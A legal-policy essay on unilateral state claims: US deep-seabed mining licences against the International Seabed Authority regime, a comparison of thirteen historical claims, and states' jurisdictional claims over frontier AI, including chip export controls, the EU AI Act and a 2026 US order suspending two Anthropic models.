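The United States holds that exploring and mining the deep seabed are freedoms of the high seas. In its view, a state must exercise them with "reasonable regard" for other states' interests in exercising the same freedoms, or others recognised by general principles of international law. Congress wrote this position into the 1980 act, and NOAA repeated it in January 2026. NOAA added that the United States accepts the convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean as custom that binds all states, but not Part XI, on the deep seabed, or the 1994 Agreement.

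The United States claims a right to take minerals without owning the seabed, and the duty of reasonable regard limits that right. If every state has the freedom to mine, a foreign company that explores under a contract with the Authority is using that freedom too. An American miner that stripped the nodules from the foreign company's site could be breaking the rule on which the American claim rests. The Metals Company can partly avoid this problem because its application overlaps with its own subsidiaries' contracts, but an applicant whose area overlapped with an unrelated company's contract could not avoid it in this way.

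One commenter warned NOAA that conflicting licences could increase the risk of armed conflict, a risk the 1980 act requires the agency to consider before it issues a licence. NOAA replied that its rule only changed procedures and so did not raise these international questions. The questions will be harder to avoid when NOAA decides on a permit.

### Does the ban bind states outside the convention?

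Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, answered Trump's order by saying that no state may exploit these minerals alone, outside the convention's legal framework. She called it a "common understanding" that this prohibition binds even states that have not ratified the convention. According to Just Security, the Authority had said the same about The Metals Company's plans and cited customary international law.

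Considerable evidence supports this view. No state voted against the 1970 declaration on the common heritage of mankind, and the United States voted for it. Nearly every state able to mine has since joined the convention. The Authority has 31 exploration contracts in force, which involve China, Russia, Japan, India, France, Germany and Britain, among others. Several of these states once licensed seabed mining themselves. Alberts and Alegría found no other country that now accepts applications to mine international waters on its own authority. This practice is widespread and includes most of the states that the rule specially affects.

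A customary rule against unilateral mining is harder to prove. Most of the states concerned are bound by the convention, so, as in the 1969 *North Sea* cases, their conduct is weak evidence of custom. Few states remain outside the convention, and hardly any of those could mine the deep ocean. Nobody has mined it commercially under any system, so the absence of unilateral mining may reflect cost and technical difficulty as much as a sense of legal duty. The 1970 declaration is limited evidence because governments supported it without agreeing on what it meant.

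How treaty members treat outsiders is better evidence, and their reactions in 2025 support the Authority's position. China's foreign ministry said that the American move violated international law, and a European Commission spokesperson agreed with Carvalho. Both treated the ban as a rule for every state, rather than claiming that the United States had broken a treaty it never joined.

The United States itself accepts that no state may claim the deep seabed as territory. There is a good but not conclusive case that custom also forbids a state to authorise mining there without any common arrangement. The case that custom requires non-members to follow the Authority's detailed procedures is much weaker, because those procedures depend on an institution that the treaty created. Carvalho's statement that all mining must take place within the convention's framework therefore goes somewhat beyond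 the evidence.

### Has the United States objected persistently?

If the ban is customary international law, the United States could still be exempt as a persistent objector, provided that it objected in time and has maintained its objection since.

The US record in the 1980s fits this well. The United States passed the 1980 act, voted against the convention, and defended its licences in diplomatic notes. It has since kept the act in force and publicly renewed the licences that Lockheed Martin now holds.

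The US record before and after is more awkward. In 1966 President Johnson said that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings", and the Nixon administration supported the 1970 declaration. The United States later signed the 1994 Agreement, which had largely met its objections to Part XI. According to *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining*, it then did nothing about mining in the area for three decades except renew licences routinely, and in effect left the matter to the Authority. The United States also often described much of the convention as customary law. *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, adds that the country helped negotiate a new agreement under the convention on protecting marine life in the high seas.

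Just Security argues that until April 2025 the United States appeared to accept common management of deep-seabed minerals. Part of its evidence is a 2012 letter in which Lockheed's chief executive told the Senate that investments worth billions of dollars needed "clear legal rights" under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Although the letter is good evidence of investors' views, it reveals little about the American government's legal views, because a company's statement is not state practice unless the government adopts it.

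The United States was therefore a clear objector until 1994 and an ambiguous one afterwards. Renewing a licence does little to publicise an objection, and after the United States signed the 1994 Agreement, a foreign government could reasonably have thought the dispute was over. However, Congress never repealed the act, and nobody had much reason to argue about mining that was not imminent.

A successful persistent-objector defence would exempt the United States from the rule. But the United States needs other states to recognise what it does under that exemption, and they would not have to. The exemption also would not cover Canada, The Metals Company's home state, which has joined the convention.

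### Protests and calls for a pause

China and the European Commission objected on legal grounds. China also has a stake in the International Seabed Authority's system because it holds the most exploration contracts. e-mc2.gr's *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company’s Bid to Exploit Metals* reports that Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, attacked The Metals Company's bid mainly for the damage that mining could do. He said the area of the Pacific under consideration was the size of India and asked whether a lifeless ocean floor was the right legacy for children.

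Many other governments share his concern. In 2025, 33 states wanted a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban on mining in international waters, and the number had risen to 46 when Alberts and Alegría wrote in 2026. A government can support a moratorium, which would also stop mining under the Authority's licence, without taking a position on the rights of non-members, so not all of these states should be counted as protesting against the American claim. China wants mining to go ahead under the Authority, so it can join these governments in opposing an American permit and still disagree with them about what the Authority should do next.

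The United States has less official support than it had in 1984, because the seven countries that agreed at the time to respect its licences have all joined the convention. Trump's order encouraged cooperation with allies, but The Metals Company's announced partnerships are with foreign companies, whose cooperation does not amount to recognition by their governments.

The Authority has dealt cautiously with contractors that also apply for US licences. In July 2025 its Council asked its legal and technical experts to investigate whether contractors were meeting their obligations. The Metals Company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries still held their contracts in October 2026, according to The Legal 500, and the company was still sending environmental data to the Authority's database in spring 2026. Cancelling the contracts would punish the company, but it would also hurt Nauru and Tonga, which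 sponsor them, and remove the Authority's main leverage over the company.

Members could also respond by finishing their own regulations, which they were still negotiating in Jamaica in March 2026. *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* suggests that an American permit might push them to move faster, because other countries might otherwise start mining alone for fear of being left behind. If the Authority offered a workable way to get a mining contract, companies would have less reason to seek an American permit. Barron's complaint about delay would also be weaker. It is a fair criticism of the Authority at present, but it does not prove that a non-member may mine without the Authority.

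### Ships, smelters and buyers

A miner needs a ship, a processing plant, insurance, credit and customers, and any of these may subject it to the law of a state that belongs to the convention. Member states must not recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the Authority's system. Just Security argues that they must also keep their nationals from taking part in unilateral American mining, and notes that The Metals Company's American subsidiary relies heavily on people who are not US nationals.

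Processing may provide the first real test. The Metals Company wants to build a plant in Brownsville, Texas, but Barron admitted in November 2026 that it would be a challenge to have it ready for the first nodules. The company may therefore send them to PAMCO, a Japanese firm with an existing plant in Hachinohe, and its staff were there that month to plan the necessary changes. Japan belongs to the convention and has exploration contracts with the Authority. Knowingly letting the nodules in would weaken the claim that the ban binds everyone, and other members could accuse Japan of breaking its treaty obligations. If Japan kept them out, the company would have to wait for the Texas plant or find another one.

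The mining ship, the *Hidden Gem*, belongs to Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland. Switzerland is also a member of the International Seabed Authority, so its government could come under pressure to stop Allseas from taking part, as could the state whose flag the ship flies.

Banks and insurers will want to know whether the company owns the nodules it brings up. A lender cannot safely accept them as security if a court in the port of arrival might refuse to recognise the company's title, and an insurer would face the same doubt if a cargo were seized. The Legal 500 warns that companies mining under American authority face legal risks under other countries' domestic laws. Buyers of finished metal are harder to control, because seabed nickel looks like any other nickel once a refinery has mixed it with metal from elsewhere. Governments that want to refuse recognition therefore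 have their best chance before the nodules are refined.

The US government could make up for some of this foreign reluctance with its own money. Two of its agencies are considering support for the Brownsville plant. The Metals Company had about $123 million in cash and available credit at the end of September, and it does not plan to raise other capital until at least one of its federal funding applications is settled. With enough support, American ships, plants and buyers might eventually handle the nodules from start to finish. The project would then need little from other countries except that they not interfere at sea. But it would do little to change the law, because the United States would still be the only state whose practice supported the claim.

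## What separated accepted claims from refused ones

Other states accepted almost all of the American claim to the continental shelf but rejected the equatorial states' claim to the geostationary orbit. In most cases, they accepted part of what the claimant wanted or agreed on a common rule instead.

Seven conditions might explain why states accepted some claims and refused others. A claim may be more likely to be accepted if other states can copy it and gain from it, and if the claimant asks only for powers with a stated purpose, leaves alone the freedoms that others value, and has the practical means to act on its claim. It may also help if the main objectors are few or get something in return, if no treaty already covers the matter, and if a conference or agency is ready to write the claim into a general rule.

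### Thirteen claims compared

In the table, "later" means a condition was absent at first but present before the outcome. The last column shows the number of years from the claim to the treaty, standard or settlement that largely decided it. Several ratings are debatable, especially those marked "partly".

| Claim | Others could copy it and gain | Stated purposes only | Valued freedoms intact | Claimant could act | Objectors few or compensated | Free of earlier treaties | Forum ready | Outcome | Years |
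|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental shelf, US, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Accepted | 13 |
| Fishery zones, US, 1945 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Later | Never used | – |
| 200-mile zone, Chile and Peru, 1947 | Yes | Later | Partly | Yes | Later | Yes | Later | Accepted in narrower form | 35 |
| Satellites over other states, Soviet Union and US, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Accepted | 10 |
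| Arctic pollution rules, Canada, 1970 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Later | Partly | Yes | Accepted for icy waters | 12 |
| 50-mile fishing limit, Iceland, 1971 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Britain gave way to a wider limit | 5 |
| Geostationary orbit, equatorial states, 1976 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Refused | – |
| Seabed licences, US and allies, 1980 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Refused by most states, but treaty changed | 14 |
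| Double hulls, US, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Similar world standard | 2 |
| High-seas fishing seizures, Canada, 1994 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Withdrawn, with a narrower power by treaty | 1 |
| Charge on airline emissions, EU, 2008 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Suspended for long-haul flights, with a weaker world scheme | 8 |
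| Space resources, US, 2015 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Undecided | 11 so far |
| Seabed licences, US, 2025 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Undecided | 1 so far |

### Exceptions to each condition

Whether other states could copy a claim comes closest to separating the accepted claims in the table from the refused ones. Any coastal state could repeat the claims to the continental shelf and the 200-mile zone, while hardly any state off the equator could gain from national ownership of geostationary orbit. But Canada got its Arctic rules into the 1982 convention even though few countries have icy coasts. Most governments had little reason to refuse, because few of their ships sailed in the Arctic. Other states could also have copied Truman's fishery zones, but those came to nothing, so the ability to copy a claim was not enough by itself.

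Limiting a claim to stated purposes was not enough to get it accepted. The seabed licences of 1980 and the EU's charge on airlines were both narrow in purpose, but the governments that mattered most rejected them. However, no claimant in the table obtained full sovereignty over a new area. Chile and Peru prevailed only after other states had separated control of fish and minerals from control of ships.

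Iceland ended fishing that British crews had done for centuries, which makes it the clearest exception to the idea that a claimant must respect existing freedoms. Acceptance depended on which freedom the claimant took away. Governments eventually gave up the freedom to fish near foreign coasts, but the naval powers kept the freedom to sail and fly there.

A claimant that can enforce its rule makes objectors respond, but they may respond by retaliating. Peru could enforce its claim by seizing tuna boats, while the equatorial states had no way to enforce theirs against satellites. Yet the EU backed down even though it controlled its own airports, and Canada dropped the power it had used against the *Estai*.

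A claim can survive many objectors, as Chile and Peru's claims did even though most of the maritime powers opposed them at first. But a single strong objector can be enough to stop a claim. In the turbot dispute, Canada had to withdraw its rules, and its main opponent, the EU, also got a larger quota.

An earlier treaty gives objectors a text to rely on and can prevent its members from making the same claim, as the 1982 convention does with seabed mining today. But some treaties leave room for a claim. A treaty on pollution from ships already existed in 1990, and it left the United States free to set conditions for entering its own ports. The lack of a treaty does not guarantee acceptance either, since the licences of 1980 were refused when no treaty was in force.

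Almost every dispute after the 1950s involved an international forum, including those in which the claim was refused, so the presence of a forum explains little about which claims were accepted. A court upheld Norway's baselines without a conference. A forum can also produce a rule opposite to the one a state claimed, as the UN conference did for the deep seabed.

A combination of conditions fits the cases in the table better than any single condition. Claims did well when the states best placed to resist could use the same rule themselves, or received something they valued more. Britain gained a 200-mile fishing zone, and the naval powers obtained secure passage through straits. The satellite operators had no comparable offer in 1976.

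### How much thirteen cases can prove

These claims are few and not independent of one another. Iceland benefited from two decades of Latin American pressure, and the licences of 2025 revive those of 1980. The conditions also tend to occur together. The shelf claim met nearly all of them and the orbit claim almost none, so comparing the two cannot show which condition decided the result.

Truman's two proclamations, one on the continental shelf and one on fisheries, differed mainly in that foreigners already used the fisheries. The EU's charge on airlines and its reporting duty for ships differed mainly in how much they cost foreign companies. Both pairs suggest that acceptance depends heavily on how much a claim burdens existing users.

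Nine of the thirteen claims concern the sea, where a coast gives the claimant a visible connection to the place and a base for patrol boats. Lawyers also remember the claims that became law or caused a crisis, but some governments must have made claims that their neighbours quietly ignored, and others may have got what they wanted without anyone writing about it. Hindsight affects the ratings too, because it is easy to call a freedom "valued" once states have fought for it.

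### Power

One explanation is that powerful states get the rules they want. In 1953 the Belgian jurist Charles de Visscher compared custom to a road that forms across empty land as people walk over it. Some walkers leave deeper footprints because they are heavier or pass more often. *Power, Obligation, and Customary International Law* (Byers 2001) gives the example of Tuvalu, an island country of about 10,600 people, which has the same formal right as the United States to shape custom but far fewer occasions to do so.

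Powerful states can also use their leverage on one subject to win support on an unrelated one. Byers recounts how the United States used aid, loans and diplomatic favours to win support for the 1990 Security Council resolution that authorised the Gulf War. Yemen voted against it and lost $70 million a year in American aid, a loss Byers expects other poor states to remember.

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner described a similar kind of coercion in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999). They compared it to predatory pricing, in which a monopolist sells at a loss to ruin one rival and frighten off the next. A strong state may likewise find it worthwhile to punish a weak one, even if this also hurts the strong state, if others then give in without resisting. Goldsmith and Posner did not think coercion explained most custom, though.

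If power decided these disputes, strong states' claims would succeed and weak states' would fail. Strong states would also do better through custom than in treaty conferences, where every country has a vote. For this reason, the American international lawyer Michael Reisman advised the United States in 1987 to shift its law-making efforts towards custom.

The claims to the shelf, satellite overflight and the geostationary orbit turned out as this theory predicts, but the fishing disputes did not. Chile, Peru and Iceland prevailed against countries with much stronger navies. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States failed to get its seabed licences accepted, even with seven industrialised partners.

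Iceland did have leverage, because NATO needed the base at Keflavik. But if power means whatever leverage a state turns out to have had, the theory that power decides which claims are accepted could be made to fit any result afterwards, so it predicts nothing. The theory is better at explaining what the accepted rules contain. The great powers could not stop the 200-mile zone, but they made sure that their warships could still cross it.

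Byers had argued that *opinio juris* restrains the strong, because conduct counts towards custom only when states believe it is lawful. The French lawyer Brigitte Stern, whose article he later introduced, was less optimistic. She held that powerful states create this belief and impose it on the others. Her account fits satellite overflight, where two superpowers wanted the same rule and everyone else went along. It does not fit the 200-mile zone, because Latin American and African governments spread the belief in that right while most great powers denied it.

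### Reciprocal interest

States may instead accept a claim because they expect to gain from the same rule, since a government that asserts a right against its neighbours can hardly deny them the same right. Byers explained in *The principle of reciprocity* (1999) that much of international law consists of two-way relationships based on consent, because no authority stands above states.

On this view, a claim should succeed if most of the states able to resist it would benefit from everyone applying it, even against them. A claim that reserves the benefit for a few states should fail unless they give the others something in return. The claims over the continental shelf, the economic zone and orbit all fit this pattern. Reagan's 1983 proclamation openly offered such an exchange.

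Goldsmith and Posner examined neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and jurisdiction at sea, and concluded that most supposed customs are a "pure coincidence of interest", in which states do what they would have done anyway. They attributed the rest to coercion or to repeated dealings between two states, where each is tempted to cheat but holds back because the other could retaliate. They doubted that general patterns of behaviour among many states exist.

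Their account works for the continental shelf, since every coastal government wanted its own oil. It works less well for the exclusive economic zone. Some coastal states would prefer to keep foreign warships out of their zones, and a rule against doing so requires restraint they would not otherwise show. Large and small states on every continent also claim such zones, which looks very much like a general pattern.

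*Translation of Common Sense*, a reply to more recent work in the same tradition, takes a more moderate view. It accepts that states shape custom to suit themselves, but points out that the process can restrict them in the short term while serving their long-term interests. For example, the United States long refused to claim the tuna off its own coast, which protected its fleet off Latin America.

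A state's interests can be hard to identify in advance because its government has to choose between competing groups at home, such as American coastal fishermen and the tuna fleet. But an observer in 1974 could have counted the states that stood to gain from wider fishing limits and found that they were a majority of maritime countries, as five judges of the International Court in effect did. The theory's prediction could therefore have proved wrong, and the theory explains more of these outcomes than power does.

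### Fair procedure and clear rules

Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, asked in 1990 why states obey rules that nobody can force on them. He argued that states tend to comply with a rule when they regard it as legitimate, meaning mainly that it was made through a proper process. He also thought a rule needs a clear text, has to treat like cases alike, and should fit into the wider system of rules about making law.

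If Franck is right, states are likely to resist even a well-meant claim when the claimant leaves them out of the decision. Foreign governments reacted this way to the EU's airline charge, and trade judges objected to the first American shrimp ban partly for this reason. Franck's theory also implies that clear rules last longer than vague ones. The exploitability test for the continental shelf caused arguments from the start, whereas a 200-mile limit is easy to measure.

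Other cases count against the theory. States widely accepted the shelf doctrine even though its outer limit was unclear and there had been little prior negotiation. Three governments settled the Arctic article in private, and the other delegations then accepted it. A fair procedure may reduce resistance, but states have accepted rules without one when the rules suited them or imposed little burden on them.

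### Several states regulating the same thing

Two countries can regulate the same company, although they cannot both have exclusive rights to the same oilfield. In *Jurisdiction Unbound*, Krisch (2022) examined five cases of business regulation and found that states now regulate activities abroad based on quite thin connections. Many states can have a valid claim over the same conduct, with no settled order of priority among them. Krisch argues that, in practice, the largest economies write the rules.

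Krisch traces this development to lectures that F. A. Mann gave at The Hague in 1964, proposing that a state should be able to regulate whatever it had a sufficiently close contact with. A 2018 restatement of American foreign relations law adopted a similar test, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Under such a test, a government can often regulate foreigners without first persuading other states to recognise a new right. The EU's retreat on airline emissions shows that such regulation has limits, but it also supports Krisch's point about power, because China and the United States led the resistance and both had large markets of their own.

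Krisch accepts that this arrangement can help solve common problems when governments fail to cooperate. His main concern is that people in weaker states live under rules made elsewhere and cannot hold the rule-makers to account. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, which treats self-determination as a limit on such laws, cites two scholars who view them more favourably. Roger O'Keefe replied to Krisch that national rules with foreign reach serve interests that states share, and William Dodge argued that they encourage negotiation in the long run. The tanker rules support Dodge, since a world standard followed within two years, but the agreement on aviation took longer and was weaker.

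Rosalyn Higgins, a former president of the International Court of Justice, warned that without clear norms on which state has authority over whom, "all is rancour and chaos" (quoted in *Custom, Power and the Power of Rules*, 1999). Her warning applies most strongly to mining, where two governments can license different companies to work the same site. Companies can usually cope with overlapping regulations that do not contradict each other, and many follow the strictest one.

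### When an accepted rule is unfair

A claim gains legal recognition when enough states treat it as law, but this does not by itself make the resulting rule legitimate. A rule can pass every test for custom and still be unfair to countries that had no part in making it. Franck assesses legitimacy by how states see a rule, which does not fully settle whether the rule is legitimate.

Governments consent expressly to a treaty when they sign or ratify it, but usually not to a custom, as Byers notes in *The principle of legitimate expectation*, another chapter of his 1999 book. Under customary law, silence can count as consent instead. This works when a government's foreign ministry knows about a claim and is able to protest, but people under colonial rule in 1945 had no foreign ministry to protest for them. Many of their countries later gained from the shelf rule, so their lack of a say is less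 troubling in that case. Landlocked countries did take part in the law of the sea conference, but the 200-mile zone became law even though they lost by it.

A state may defend its claim by saying that it is acting for everyone. *Unilateral Jurisdiction and Global Values* (2014) considers whether one state may legislate beyond its borders to make up for the failures of the multilateral system, and argues that this depends on proof that states form a community with shared values. Even governments that share a goal can disagree about who should pursue it and at whose expense. The EU's opponents on aviation objected to the EU deciding what foreign airlines owed, though few denied that emissions were a problem.

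A state can also have a fair complaint but a bad legal claim. Other governments rejected the equatorial states' claim to the orbit but later partly addressed their complaint about access.

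## What states have claimed over frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

Governments have claimed power over the chips that run frontier AI models, the companies that sell them and the people who may use them. No state has claimed frontier AI as its own, as Truman claimed the seabed off the American coast. Each government needs some link to what it regulates, such as its territory, a person's nationality, the origin of a component, access to its market, or harm at home.

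| Assertion | Whom it concerns | Main link |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, from October 2022 | Anyone who ships certain chips to China, including foreign firms | American origin of the chips, or of the tools and software that made them |
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chip buyers in nearly every country, and holders of some AI models | The same |
| EU AI Act, in stages from 2025 | Companies that offer AI models or systems in the EU | Access to the EU market |
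| US suspension of two models, June 2026 | Anthropic and its foreign users | Anthropic's presence in the United States, and the users' nationality |
| Australian inquiry, 2026 | OpenAI | Effects in Australia |

### Chips made with American tools

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. It argued that China was using them to modernise its armed forces and monitor its population. The first rule covered chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, soon sold China chips with slower links, so BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023.

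A state can plainly control what leaves its own territory. But factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, and a control on shipments from American ports would have missed them. BIS dealt with this through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects some foreign-made goods to American export law. Suppose that a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a customer in Shanghai. The factory would work through these steps:

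1. It checks whether the chip is powerful enough to be on the American control list.
2. It checks whether the chip is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software. A chip also qualifies if the plant, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip plant meets this test, because American firms supply much of the machinery and design software.
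3. It considers where the chip is going. China counts, and since 2023 so does a company based elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China.
4. If the answer is yes each time, the factory needs an American licence, even if no American takes part in the sale and the chip never enters the United States.

The US foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to some foreign-made goods, dates from 1959. The United States widened it in 2020 to cut off supplies to the Chinese company Huawei. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei foreign-made drives without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rule, has less direct power over a company with no American business, but it can stop other firms from supplying that company with American tools.

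Of these links, the origin of a component is the most doubtful in international law. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that no known rule of international law let a state use them to claim jurisdiction over people abroad. Reagan withdrew the measure within months.

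American allies did not repeat this objection in 2022. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. In September 2024 the Dutch government also took over from the United States the licensing of two types of machine made by the Dutch company ASML. When the United States widened its rule that December, it exempted equipment from countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea negotiated permission for its companies to keep supplying their plants in China.

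These governments accepted the policy to varying degrees but did not clearly accept the legal principle. The Dutch and Japanese controls cover exports from each country's own territory, which any state may regulate. A government that asks for an exemption may only want to spare its companies a penalty.

### China objects, then copies the rule

China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that the organization could not review national security issues. In March 2025, China's foreign ministry called new American export listings an illegal unilateral sanction (CGTN, *China strongly opposes U.S. export restrictions on Chinese companies*, 2025). Two months later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, saying Huawei had probably made them in breach of American controls.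 The ministry accused Washington of abusing "long-arm jurisdiction" (Zhao, *China urges US to stop tech suppression*, 2025). China protested again in June 2026, when the United States moved to close what it considered loopholes in the chip controls (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026).

China's objections carry weight because the controls affect it more than any other state. But China weakened those objections in October 2025 by announcing a similar rule for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value, or if the makers had used certain Chinese technology. China planned to review licence applications case by case where the buyer would use the material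 for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called this a "global supply-chain power grab". China suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The two governments later agreed to extend the truce by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. By then, each government had condemned the other for relying on the same kind of link.

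China defends its export controls in general terms. In May 2025 its foreign ministry said they were consistent with international norms and not aimed at any country, according to CGTN's *China's export control measures align with international norms* (2025). In June 2026 its commerce ministry justified new restrictions on ten American entities by citing national security and international duties such as non-proliferation (MOFCOM, 2026). The ministry also presented the restrictions as a response to an American blacklist of Chinese companies, which makes them look more like retaliation than the exercise of a settled right.

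The United States has also used its controls as bargaining tools. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A government may grant licenses at its discretion, but accepting payment for an exception makes it harder to argue that security required the ban.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

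In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that extended the chip controls to nearly the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes remained largely cut off.

The diffusion rule also created the first American control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It covered unpublished weights of models whose training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to these weights, so American export law could cover a model trained abroad if the chips used counted as American products. A foreign-made chip could count because it was made with American tools, even if foreigners had built the model entirely by themselves.

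Only ten of the EU's 27 countries were among the eighteen partners. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest. It did not argue that the United States lacked the power to impose the limits.

Most of the rule's duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries it had reduced to "second-tier status". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, still described the rule a year later as under a non-enforcement policy. The United States therefore gave up its broadest claim over AI before other states had to obey it, without conceding that the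 claim was unlawful.

### The EU AI Act outside Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bases its claim over foreign companies mainly on their access to the European market. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are established. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used there. The drafters added this test so that a European firm could not avoid the law by sending work abroad for a foreign AI system to do. The test applies to AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, but not to the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models.

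Those duties began in August 2025 for new models. Providers must document how they built a model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the diffusion rule. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

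On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Through the AI Act, the EU regulates some of what companies do in California, much as it tried to charge airlines for emissions outside Europe. The EU's highest court would probably uphold the Act on the same ground it used to uphold the airline charge. But the Act places fewer demands on foreign governments, because it excludes military and national security uses and exempts some foreign public authorities that work with European police.

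The American reaction has been political. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against those companies. Neither man denied that a state has the right to set conditions for selling AI in its own market.

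Other governments also base their claims over foreign AI providers on links to their own markets. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, and its internet regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects its market or users, and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, as in the EU. Regulating through market access is the most widely shared practice so far, and it requires the least of other states because each government controls only entry to its own market.

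### Two models suspended for 18 days

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent a letter to the American AI company Anthropic about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

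The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. The restriction covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. According to Mayer Brown, the company could not tell foreign users from American ones at such short notice.

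Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter. Anthropic later said the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company argued the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

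### Doubts under American law

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. BIS often sends such "is informed" letters about chips for particular Chinese buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented. The risk of Chinese military use does not obviously justify a ban that also covers civilians from countries such as Canada.

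Lutnick also assumed in his order that a foreigner who types a question into a model receives an export. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would give BIS power over such access.

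The government's best reply is to cite distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in large numbers and trains its own model on them. If this can transfer much of what a model is able to do, giving a rival access to the model is closer to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay answers that BIS excludes compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. This argument is sound as a reading of the regulations but less convincing about the danger, because distilling a model may be far easier than reconstructing source code.

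Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers.

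These objections concern the department's authority under American statutes. The order had a stronger basis in international law than the foreign direct product rule, because it addressed an American company that controlled access to its own product. One letter to the company in California was enough to remove the models everywhere, without any American official having to enforce the order abroad.

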